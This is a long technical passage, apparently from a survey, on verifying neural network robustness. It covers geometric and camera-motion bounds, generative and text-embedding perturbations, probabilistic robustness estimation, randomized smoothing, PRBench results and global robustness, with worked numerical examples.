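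DeepG, a method that Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses each such curve between two straight lines. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) breaks it down into three steps, which are easy to follow for the lower line of one pixel with θ between 0 and 10 degrees:

1. Sample some angles and fit a line below the samples. If the pixel is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 at 0, 5 and 10 degrees, the line 0.2 + 0.04·θ fits. It may still be too high between the samples.
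2. Find an upper limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change, for example 0.05 per degree.
3. Lower the line by a safe margin. No angle is more than 2.5 degrees from a sample, so the curve can fall at most 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 below the line. The line 0.075 + 0.04·θ is therefore sound.

With 101 samples instead of three, the required margin would be 0.0025. Because the lines still depend on θ, the verifier keeps most of the information about how the pixel values change together. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG this way with DeepPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through the network.

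A single line fits a strongly bent curve badly, so *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several line segments for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. It resolves up to 32 per cent more cases than earlier methods.

For large networks, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GeoRobust, which searches for the worst transformation by running the network on transformed images and repeatedly dividing the most promising parameter ranges. It relies on the network's output changing at a limited rate but doesn't need to know that rate, which makes it practical for networks whose internal bounds would be too loose to be useful. But without a known rate, a search that stops after finitely many runs cannot rule out a narrow failure between the points it has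 tried.

### Camera motion

Moving a camera is harder to encode than rotating an image, because near objects shift more than far ones and can block them from view. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms to compute what the camera would see from each position. The network has to recognise one of 20 types of object while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another.

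The radii are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give as examples 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) for movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation. With intervals of that radius, covering one centimetre of movement along a line would take 500 proofs, if every proof succeeded. Covering a cube one centimetre wide would take 125 million, even with the camera's orientation fixed.

The competition version also loses the advantage of having only one parameter, because it gives the verifier a box bounded by each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. This box contains many images that no camera position would produce.

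*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) avoids the scan by deriving a formula that gives each pixel's value from the camera's position. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface. The paper reports proofs up to 89 per cent faster and bounds up to 7 per cent tighter than earlier work. It also finds systematic weaknesses to changes in camera position in networks from the verification competition, and practical ones in a runway classifier. The method suits runways well because they are nearly flat, but it doesn't suit a furnished room, where a chair appears to shift against the wall behind it as the camera moves and one homography cannot describe both.

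### Changes drawn by a generative model

Many natural changes, such as how snow alters the look of a street, have no known formula, but a generative model can learn them from examples. The model takes an image and a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and returns a changed version of the image. The verifier treats the generative model and the classifier as one network and checks every latent code within some distance of a typical one.

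*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which is also a chapter of Robey's thesis, develops this method. The generators use S-shaped activation functions, which straight lines fit only roughly, so the verifier starts with a coarse approximation. If it finds a counterexample that does not hold for the real network, it refines the approximation and tries again.

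Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind for shear, which slants an image sideways. The generator slants handwritten digits. Another network estimates a typical shear for each image, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier recognises every version whose latent code lies in a ball around that estimate. The radius of the ball is hard to interpret because a distance between latent codes has no natural unit, unlike the angle of a slant, and the same distance may correspond to a different slant on each image.

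A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator produces. Applying it to real images requires assuming that the generator can produce every real change of interest within the chosen radius, and that each image it produces there should keep the original label. The proof supports neither assumption. In the simulated nightfall described earlier, a proof that the example network is right at every light level would be correct, but the images it covers leave out the background signal that the real camera subtracts.

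Another competition benchmark, cGAN, depends even more on its generator, which draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, which keeps the search space small. Because the proof uses no photographs, the property could hold even if both networks were wrong about real cars, for example if the generator drew all distant cars too small and the second network had learned to estimate distance from those sizes.

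### Boxes around reworded sentences

Text has no small changes of the kind that pixels allow, because a word is either replaced or not. Verifiers therefore work on the embeddings of sentences. The safeNLP benchmark, by Casadio, Komendantskaya and others, builds its properties as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the class that matters. In one dataset, these are questions from users who want to know whether they are talking to a robot. The other dataset concerns medical advice from chatbots.
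2. Produce variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna reword the sentence.
3. Turn every variant into an embedding, which here has 30 numbers.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all the embeddings.
5. Prove that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box.

The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the best verifier decided all of these queries. Producing the proofs is easier than working out what the proofs imply about sentences.

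Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three variants of a sentence lay at (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). The box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.9. Its corner (0.6, 0.9) is far from all three variants, and perhaps no sentence has that embedding, in which case a counterexample there would be a false alarm. If a sentence with a different meaning had that embedding, a successful proof would guarantee that the classifier gets it wrong. A fourth rewording at (0.7, 0.5) would lie outside the box, so the proof would not cover it. With 30 numbers, the box has about a billion corners, and a few dozen variants can occupy only a tiny part of it.

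Better variants would make the box more representative, but also larger, which would make the property harder to prove. An engineer could at least check how many new rewordings, written by people who have not seen the others, fall inside the box. The benchmark also has boxes only for the class that matters, so a classifier that always chose this class would pass every test. The proofs therefore mean little without the error rate on sentences outside that class.

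### Blur and noise together

A vibrating camera in poor light produces blur and noise at once, and proving robustness to each separately does not prove robustness to both together. In the example network, a brightness shift of up to 0.3 or noise of up to 0.3 on each input leaves a margin of at least 0.4 when applied alone. Together they can turn (1, 0.5) into (0.7, −0.1), where the margin is −0.2.

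*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presented VeriDou, a tool for such combinations. It gives every entry of the blur kernel its own variable and every pixel its own noise, and puts both into one linear layer in front of the network. This encoding also covers intermediate angles, which Brückner and Lomuscio's kernels leave out.

The tool found many more violations than tests of one kind of change. For motion blur at 0 degrees, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier, the results for 300 queries were:

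| Perturbation | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur with a fixed pattern | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Blur with free kernel entries | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free kernel entries and noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free kernel entries and noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

Some increase was inevitable, because each set includes the one before it. More importantly, the free kernels include changes that are not blur. The weights of a true blur add up to 1, which preserves overall brightness. In the kernel that Duong and colleagues give for angles between 0 and 45 degrees, 11 weights vary freely between 0 and 0.2, so their sum can range from 0 to 2.2. Some counterexamples may therefore be mainly darker or brighter versions of the image.

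In their main comparison of methods, Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples that an automatic measure rated as similar to the original. Even so, the combined changes produced counterexamples in 65 to 99 per cent of queries on four of the five benchmarks, and in 24 per cent on the fifth, whose networks had robust training. Noise alone produced them in at most 20 per cent of queries. The networks clearly have weaknesses that proofs about each change separately miss, but requiring the kernel's weights to add up to 1 would give a better estimate of how many of these weaknesses real cameras could expose.

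### Noise shaped by the data

Another alternative to the ball is a set whose shape depends on the data. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the vote to compute a certified radius, with a small chance of error. Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in every direction. This method finds the 500 training images nearest to the input, measures the directions in which they differ, and adds the most noise in the directions where they differ most.

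The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. If the neighbours have a variance of λ along some direction and the vote gives a radius r, the region extends r·√λ in that direction. With r = 0.75, it extends 0.3 along a direction where the standard deviation is 0.4, but only 0.015 where the standard deviation is 0.02.

On photographs of celebrities, with a network that decides whether a person is smiling, the share of images both classified correctly and certified was:

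| Noise level σ | Equal noise (%) | Shaped noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93 | 92 |
| 0.10 | 72 | 92 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 92 |
| 1.00 | 45 | 86 |

Niazi and colleagues point out, however, that the same σ does not mean the same amount of noise. Equal noise at σ = 0.5 obscures the face so much that the network always predicts "no smile". Shaped noise at the same σ is scaled down to the size of the differences between neighbouring faces. The network had also not been retrained on noisy images, although such retraining is common for ordinary smoothing. When the noise was matched in size, restricting it to the neighbours' directions accounted for an important part of the benefit, and scaling it by the variance helped further.

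A harder problem is that when the task is to detect smiles, the perturbations may change the correct answer. Neighbouring faces differ in their smiles, among other things, and Niazi and colleagues list altered smiles and opened or closed mouths among the changes their noise produces. If a region contains both smiling and unsmiling versions of a face, a certificate that the answer stays "smile" throughout guarantees some wrong answers. The data show which changes are common, but not which preserve the label.

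The guarantee also holds only while the shape of the noise stays fixed. Niazi and colleagues use the neighbours of the original image x to shape the noise, then certify the vote under that noise for every altered image z in the ellipsoid. A deployed system would receive z without knowing x. If it used the neighbours of z instead, the noise would differ and the certificate would not apply to its answer. The ellipsoid also has zero width in all but at most 500 directions, while even a small CIFAR image has 3,072. Almost any sensor noise, however faint, would therefore move a photograph outside the certified region.

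## Probabilistic robustness and the link between random and worst-case errors

One counterexample is enough to refute local robustness, however rarely it would occur by chance. Probabilistic robustness measures how often the answer holds when the perturbation is random. For a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a perturbation δ drawn from a stated distribution, it is

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

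Around (1, 0.5), the example network is not locally robust at ε = 0.6, but under uniform noise it misclassifies only one perturbed input in twelve, so PR is 91.7 per cent. Failures begin at the critical radius of 0.5. The failure probability shows how quickly they become common beyond it. For ε between 0.5 and 1, this probability is (ε − 0.5)/(2ε), which is about 1 per cent at 0.51, 8.3 per cent at 0.6 and 25 per cent at 1.

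*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure in its complementary form, as the probability that a property is violated. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) writes it with the network's own answer f(x) in place of the correct label, so this measure, too, can require either a correct answer or an unchanged one.

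A failure probability of zero is slightly weaker than local robustness. At ε = 0.5, the square contains points such as (1, 0), where the two classes tie, and a tie counts as a failure. But these points form a line with no area, so a random draw hits them with probability zero.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the failure probability is p. The chance that n independent draws all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5 per cent, a run without failures is good evidence against it. The limit is where

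(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n failure-free draws, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 36 draws the limit is one in twelve, and the example network at ε = 0.6 would indeed get through 36 draws only 4.4 per cent of the time. Greater confidence is fairly cheap, since 99.9 per cent needs only 2.3 times as many draws. Smaller probabilities are expensive: a limit of one in a billion takes three billion draws.

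### Estimating rare failures

Webb and colleagues reduce this cost with adaptive multi-level splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Take ε = 0.5005 in the example network, where the true failure probability is 0.0005, or one in 2,000:

1. Draw 1,000 random points from the square and compute their margins.
2. Keep the 100 points with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them, about 0.2, becomes the cut-off.
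3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 points again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the square or takes the margin above the cut-off.
4. Repeat. The next cut-offs are about 0.02 and 0.001. After that, about half the points have a margin of zero or less, and the procedure stops.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary draws would find no failure about 61 per cent of the time. Every small step in the splitting method also runs the network, so in theory the method takes considerable compute even for common failures. But making a failure ten times rarer adds one round instead of multiplying the number of draws by ten. If the property cannot be violated, the cut-offs never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen floor and report zero.

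They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown which of 500 properties of this network could be violated, and 172 could. The splitting method found a counterexample for each of the 172 and none for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

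An estimate of zero from splitting is weaker evidence than a bound from the 3/n rule, because it has no stated confidence level. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) did not use the method because it appeared to lack such a guarantee. Splitting also needs the margin to fall gradually as inputs approach a failure. If a network failed only in a tiny region surrounded by high margins, the margins of the surviving points would not indicate where that region was.

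Failure probabilities can show changes that a yes-or-no verdict misses. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during certified training against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures under random changes of up to 0.2 became rarer, but failures under changes of up to 0.3 began to increase again after about 20 passes through the data.

### Networks that label every pixel

A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image, for example as "road" or "pavement", so it produces hundreds of thousands of labels for one perturbed image. Bounding each pixel's failure probability and adding up the bounds is useless with so many pixels, because a bound of 0.1 per cent on each of 250,000 pixels adds up to 250, and a probability is never more than 1.

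Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, instead give each perturbed image a single score, such as the largest shift in any class score at any pixel. They then use conformal inference to calculate, from a sample of scores, a limit that a new score will probably not exceed. They draw m random perturbations and sort the scores. The score of a new perturbation from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it is no higher than the ℓ-th smallest score with a probability of at least ℓ/(m + 1). If m is 999, a new score is no higher than the 990th smallest with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

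This 99 per cent is an average over all possible samples, and an unlucky sample gives a limit that is too low. Hashemi and colleagues therefore add a confidence level for the sample actually drawn. If the limit is the 990th of 999 scores, the confidence that it covers 99 per cent of new perturbations is only about 54 per cent. Using the 995th score raises the confidence to about 97 per cent. Using the largest of 300 scores gives 95 per cent confidence, which matches the rule for failure-free draws.

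Because the score covers the whole image, the limit holds for all pixels at once. It gives a range for every class score at every pixel. A pixel is "robust" if the lowest possible score of its original class is above the highest possible score of every other class, "non-robust" if this holds for another class instead, and "unknown" if the ranges overlap.

In so many dimensions, simple ranges are wide and leave many pixels unknown. An earlier version of the method narrowed them by training a small network to imitate the large one, but that failed when the perturbation covered many pixels. The 2025 version, which needs no such training, encloses sampled outputs in a convex shape, adds a block that clips the network's outputs to this shape, and uses conformal inference only for the error that the clipping introduces. Hashemi and colleagues applied it to street scenes and medical images.

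They call the perturbed images adversarial examples, but the guarantee concerns random draws from the permitted set. An opponent could still choose one of the remaining 1 per cent and change the network's output for a "robust" pixel.

### Whether a small failure probability is enough

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications accept some risk. A network that detects objects in front of a car will almost certainly have counterexamples, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell. Calling the network "not locally robust" does not help, because the label covers both a network that fails on one in a billion perturbations and one that fails on one in ten.

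The acceptable failure probability depends on how often the network runs. At 30 frames a second, a failure rate of one in a million means one wrong frame about every nine hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have one about every 33 seconds. If the failures are independent, software that compares successive frames can discard most of them. But dirt on a lens affects every frame in the same way, so one failure may last the whole journey.

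An adversary can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, with an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that their method may miss counterexamples that are too rare.

Some attackers fall in between, because they know nothing about the network and try random noise. If one perturbation in a million works, the probability that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. A low failure probability protects against such an attacker only if something limits the number of attempts, such as a face recognition system that locks after ten rejections.

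When engineers have measured a sensor's noise, the probability of an error under that noise is more useful than a proof covering the whole perturbation ball, since the proof may require the network to withstand patterns that the sensor will never produce. That probability is the wrong measure for a spam filter or a face scanner, because an attacker can search for inputs that cause errors, even if random noise would rarely produce them.

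### Unknown noise

Even without an opponent, somebody has to choose the distribution. Most experiments use uniform or Gaussian noise because it is convenient, and engineers rarely know the real distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, whose work first appeared in 2025, respond by taking the lowest probability over a whole set of admissible distributions:

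NPPR(x) = the lowest P( f(x + δ) = y ) over every distribution in the set

They prove that, averaged over inputs, this value lies between worst-case robustness and ordinary PR under any distribution in the set. For the example network, uniform noise over the square with ε = 0.6 gives 91.7 per cent. If the set also includes uniform noise over the lower half of the square, as from a sensor that always reads x2 too low, the value falls to 83.3 per cent. If the set allows all the noise to fall on a single point, that point can be (1, −0.1), and the value is zero. In general, when the set includes every distribution, the new measure equals worst-case robustness.

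This weakens the assumption about noise but does not remove it. An engineer must now justify a set of distributions instead of a single one, which is easier if, for example, a manufacturer guarantees limits on a sensor's drift. Noise may also depend on the image, since dark regions are often noisier and fast objects more blurred. Allowing for this enlarges the set, which can lower the result but cannot raise it.

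To estimate the measure, Wang and colleagues mix several Gaussian distributions and adjust their weights, centres and shapes to reduce the classifier's margin. The estimates are lower than those for common noise distributions. But the method learns from images and the classifier's responses to them, not from recordings of noise, so it searches for harmful noise, whether or not that noise is realistic. Like an attack, the search may also miss the worst case, and then the true value is lower than the estimate.

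### PRBench

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, using 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PR is in per cent, for uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | PR, noise 0.03 | PR, noise 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
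|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 94.55 | 25 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |

Adversarial training raises both kinds of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points. Training on random noise keeps clean accuracy and raises PR, but the network still fails on every image under AutoAttack. AT-PR is a hybrid that uses PGD to look for regions full of errors and trains on them. It has the best PR in the table and loses less clean accuracy than PGD training, but takes five times as long.

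Another method trains on the worst fraction of the random perturbations. Its network reached 33.45 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but zero under an attack that used a different loss. Most of its apparent robustness was evidently due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve PR, since good adversarial training already improves it. However, their PR figures count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. This is a reasonable way to separate robustness from accuracy, but it can mislead someone choosing a classifier, for whom mistakes on clean images also matter.

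Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images classified correctly both with and without noise. At 0.03, this share is 93.3 per cent for noise training and 83.5 for PGD training. At 0.12 the order reverses, with 66.4 per cent for noise training and 79.5 for PGD training, though a network trained on Gaussian instead of uniform noise reaches 79.6, level with PGD training. Adversarial training is therefore clearly better when an attack is possible, but on this dataset it is a poor choice for mild random noise alone.

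*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* offers a partial explanation of why training on attacks also improves robustness to random noise. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss over random noise is 0.069, no more than a tenth of the perturbations can have a loss that high, so probabilistic robustness (PR) is at least 90 per cent. Lowering the average loss therefore raises the guaranteed minimum PR. The proposed method draws training examples where the loss is high, as adversarial training does, but gives the most extreme ones less weight so that a few points do not dominate.

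### From the noise error to the nearest error

A network's error rate under noise also indicates how close its nearest error may be. The relation is exact for a flat decision boundary. Suppose an input lies at an l2 distance d from such a boundary, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of its numbers. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the input across. That part is a single normally distributed number, again with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the input has. The error rate μ is the probability that this number exceeds d:

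μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Near (1, 0.5), the boundary of the example network is the line x2 = 0, at a distance of 0.5. With σ = 0.25, the network errs on about 2.3 per cent of noisy inputs. Since Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2, the formula gives a distance of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

For σ = 0.1, the formula gives these distances:

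| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

The number of dimensions does not affect these distances, but it affects the length of the noise, which is typically σ√n for an input of n numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 38.8. An error rate of 1 per cent under this noise implies an error only 0.23 from the original image, which is more than 160 times closer. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion would less than triple the distance that an attacker has to cover.

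Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a similar relation for boundaries with small curvature. Along a random direction, the boundary is typically about √n times as far away as at its nearest point. They also show that an attacker limited to combinations of m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(n/m) times the shortest distance. If m is 1 per cent of n, this factor is only 10. In the example above, this attacker could cause an error with a change of length 2.3, compared with 38.8 for typical noise.

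Experiments on four image classifiers closely matched the formula. When Fawzi and colleagues used only 1 per cent of the directions, the shortest perturbations they could find averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the predicted length. They also built a perturbation from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The words were too faint to see in the altered photograph, but the network misclassified it. An opponent with very limited control over the noise can therefore be almost as dangerous as one with full control.

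Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked the relation in the opposite direction. For each test image, they found the noise level that gives a 1 per cent error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the noise level and the distance to the error roughly fit the formula for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther from the images than the formula predicted.

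The formula is less reliable for a single image. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda, the network classified it as "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of cases, from which the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodles.

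For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the distance from a typical noisy image, rather than the original, to the nearest error. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy image as far from an error as possible.

The error rate on noisy images does not prove that a clean image has an adversarial example nearby. A classifier of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, could fail only on the longest 1 per cent of noise vectors with σ = 0.1. The nearest error would then be about 5.7 from the clean image, compared with 0.23 if the boundary were flat. A typical noisy image, however, would be 5.54 from the clean image and less than 0.2 from an error. The evidence that clean images also have errors nearby comes from experiments, in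 which the boundaries of real networks were usually flat enough for this to hold.

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because we should expect them in networks that make mistakes on noisy inputs. This accounts well for the distances from inputs to their nearest errors, but it doesn't explain why networks make so many mistakes on noisy inputs.

### Randomized smoothing

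Randomized smoothing uses the same geometry to guarantee robustness. It builds a new classifier g from a base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f most often chooses when Gaussian noise is added to x. Cohen and colleagues prove how far an opponent can move x without changing g's output.

With two classes, the argument runs as follows. Suppose f chooses class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An opponent moves x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all base classifiers that choose A with probability p around x, the one that loses most from this move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For this worst case, the share of votes for A after the move is

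Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of δ. This is above one half as long as

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

so the right-hand side is a certified radius. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, it is 0.23, the same number as before, but now with a different meaning. For the base network, an error rate of 1 per cent suggests an error about 0.23 away. For the vote, it proves that no change shorter than 0.23 alters the answer. With more than two classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

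The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. The base network f may have an error very close to x, or even at x, as long as it classifies most noisy copies of x correctly. Running f once to save time therefore gives no guarantee, even if g is certified. The two classifiers coincide when the decision boundary of f is completely flat, and the certified radius is then exactly the distance from x to that boundary.

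Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for this class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it in place of p to calculate the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 agree, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Adding copies increases this radius very slowly. The 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong certificate comes from the sampling and does not mean that 0.1 per cent of the changes within the radius succeed.

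The method needs no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works on networks that defeat ordinary verifiers. On 500 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images as the base, Cohen and colleagues got these results:

| l2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
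| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Even the larger radii allow only small changes to each pixel if an attacker changes them all. A radius of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by half of its full range, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change by only a third of one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

The vote also takes time. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the time. A prediction without certification took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images. Reducing this to 1 per cent took 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied. This never makes a certified answer wrong, but it may stop the system from answering, which can be as serious for a car as a wrong answer.

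### Whether the two improve together

If a network is robust to every change within a ball around an image, its PR on that image is 100 per cent for any noise confined to that ball, so worst-case robustness guarantees some robustness to random noise. The reverse does not hold. In PRBench, the network trained on uniform noise has a PR of at least 99 per cent on 94.9 per cent of the images it classifies correctly, but AutoAttack changes its prediction on every one of these images.

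This result is unsurprising given the formula for flat boundaries. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.017. An attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 can move an image by an l2 distance of up to 1.74, or about 100 standard deviations. For the nearest error to be that far away, the error rate under noise would have to be far smaller than any experiment could measure, so PR values of 99 and 99.99 per cent are both compatible with complete failure under attack.

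How well robustness transfers to other corruptions depends on the type of corruption. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved average accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 corruptions. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and noise training helped more with noise. But both did much worse than ordinary training under fog and changed contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 55.3 per cent with adversarial training and 85.7 per cent with ordinary training. The adversarially trained networks on RobustBench also did badly in artificial fog.

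Robustness to noise can be fragile. An ImageNet classifier trained with Gaussian noise correctly classified 57 per cent of images with the heaviest Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory. Its accuracy was only 10 per cent on the benchmark's published copies, which JPEG compression had slightly degraded. The classifier had apparently learned to cope with one exact kind of noise, and compression changed that noise enough to lower its accuracy.

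Ford and colleagues also suggest using the link to check defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Noise is much easier to test than worst-case robustness, so a defence that shows no improvement there deserves suspicion. Some sound defences may also fail this test, however. An adversarially trained digit classifier was more robust to small changes but no better in noise, because its decision boundary was not flat enough for the relation to apply.

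Larger models and datasets might improve both properties without special training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after they are altered. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an average drop of 3.2 points, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4. By the formula fitted to these results, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the rate by about 13.5 points, roughly as much as a tenfold increase in model size.

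These figures do not separate the two causes, because the larger models also tended to have more training data. Data quality seems to matter as well. The best model, a large DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3 per cent, and SigLIP models did not quite match it even with about 155 times as much data.

Despite its title, the study bears only partly on worst-case errors, because it did not use the model's gradient to search for the most harmful change within a small ball around each image. Its six groups of alterations were random changes, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, inserted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and drawings and other artistic versions of the objects. The results suggest that scale helps with many visible alterations, but a model could improve on all six groups and still fail on every image under AutoAttack, as the noise-trained network in PRBench does.

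Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images covered by geometric patterns. It became more robust to patterns with new shapes, but not to ones with new colours. Six people given a ten-class version of the task were right more than 93 per cent of the time, even when the patterns covered the images heavily.

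## Global robustness

A local proof covers one input and its surroundings. The proof that the example network chooses class A everywhere within 0.4 of (1, 0.5) does not cover (1, −0.2). Similarly, a certified accuracy of 60 per cent on the test images does not establish whether the network is robust on the next image from the camera. An engineer could run a verifier on every new input, but this can take minutes per image. A global robustness property covers a whole region or distribution of inputs, including inputs nobody has collected yet.

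In their survey, Wang and colleagues find no agreed definition of global robustness. No useful classifier can satisfy the obvious definition, which is local robustness at every input.

### Inputs near the boundary

When the inputs of the example network range over 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.5 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, the network chooses A where x2 is positive and B where it is negative. As x2 falls from 0.5 to −0.5 at x1 = 1, the margin of A falls continuously from 1 to −1, so it passes through zero. Just above the line x2 = 0, a tiny decrease in x2 changes the class. The same happens in any continuous network if a path of permitted inputs connects two inputs that the network classifies differently.

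Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, note that a network locally robust at every possible input must assign every input the same class. With ε = 0.1, for example, one can go from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5) in ten steps of 0.1. Local robustness means that no step can change the class, so both points must have the same class. This holds even if a real dataset has gaps between its classes, because one can fade a photograph of a cat into one of a dog in small steps, and every blend is also a possible input.

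Researchers have therefore weakened the requirement in several ways. Each weaker version can be tested on the input (1, 0.04), where the network predicts A with a margin of 0.08, and its neighbour (1, −0.04), where it predicts B.

### Limiting scores or allowing no answer

*Reluplex* and a companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), compare the scores of two close inputs instead of their classes. For all x and x′ in the region and every class i, the property requires that

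‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies |f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| ≤ δ

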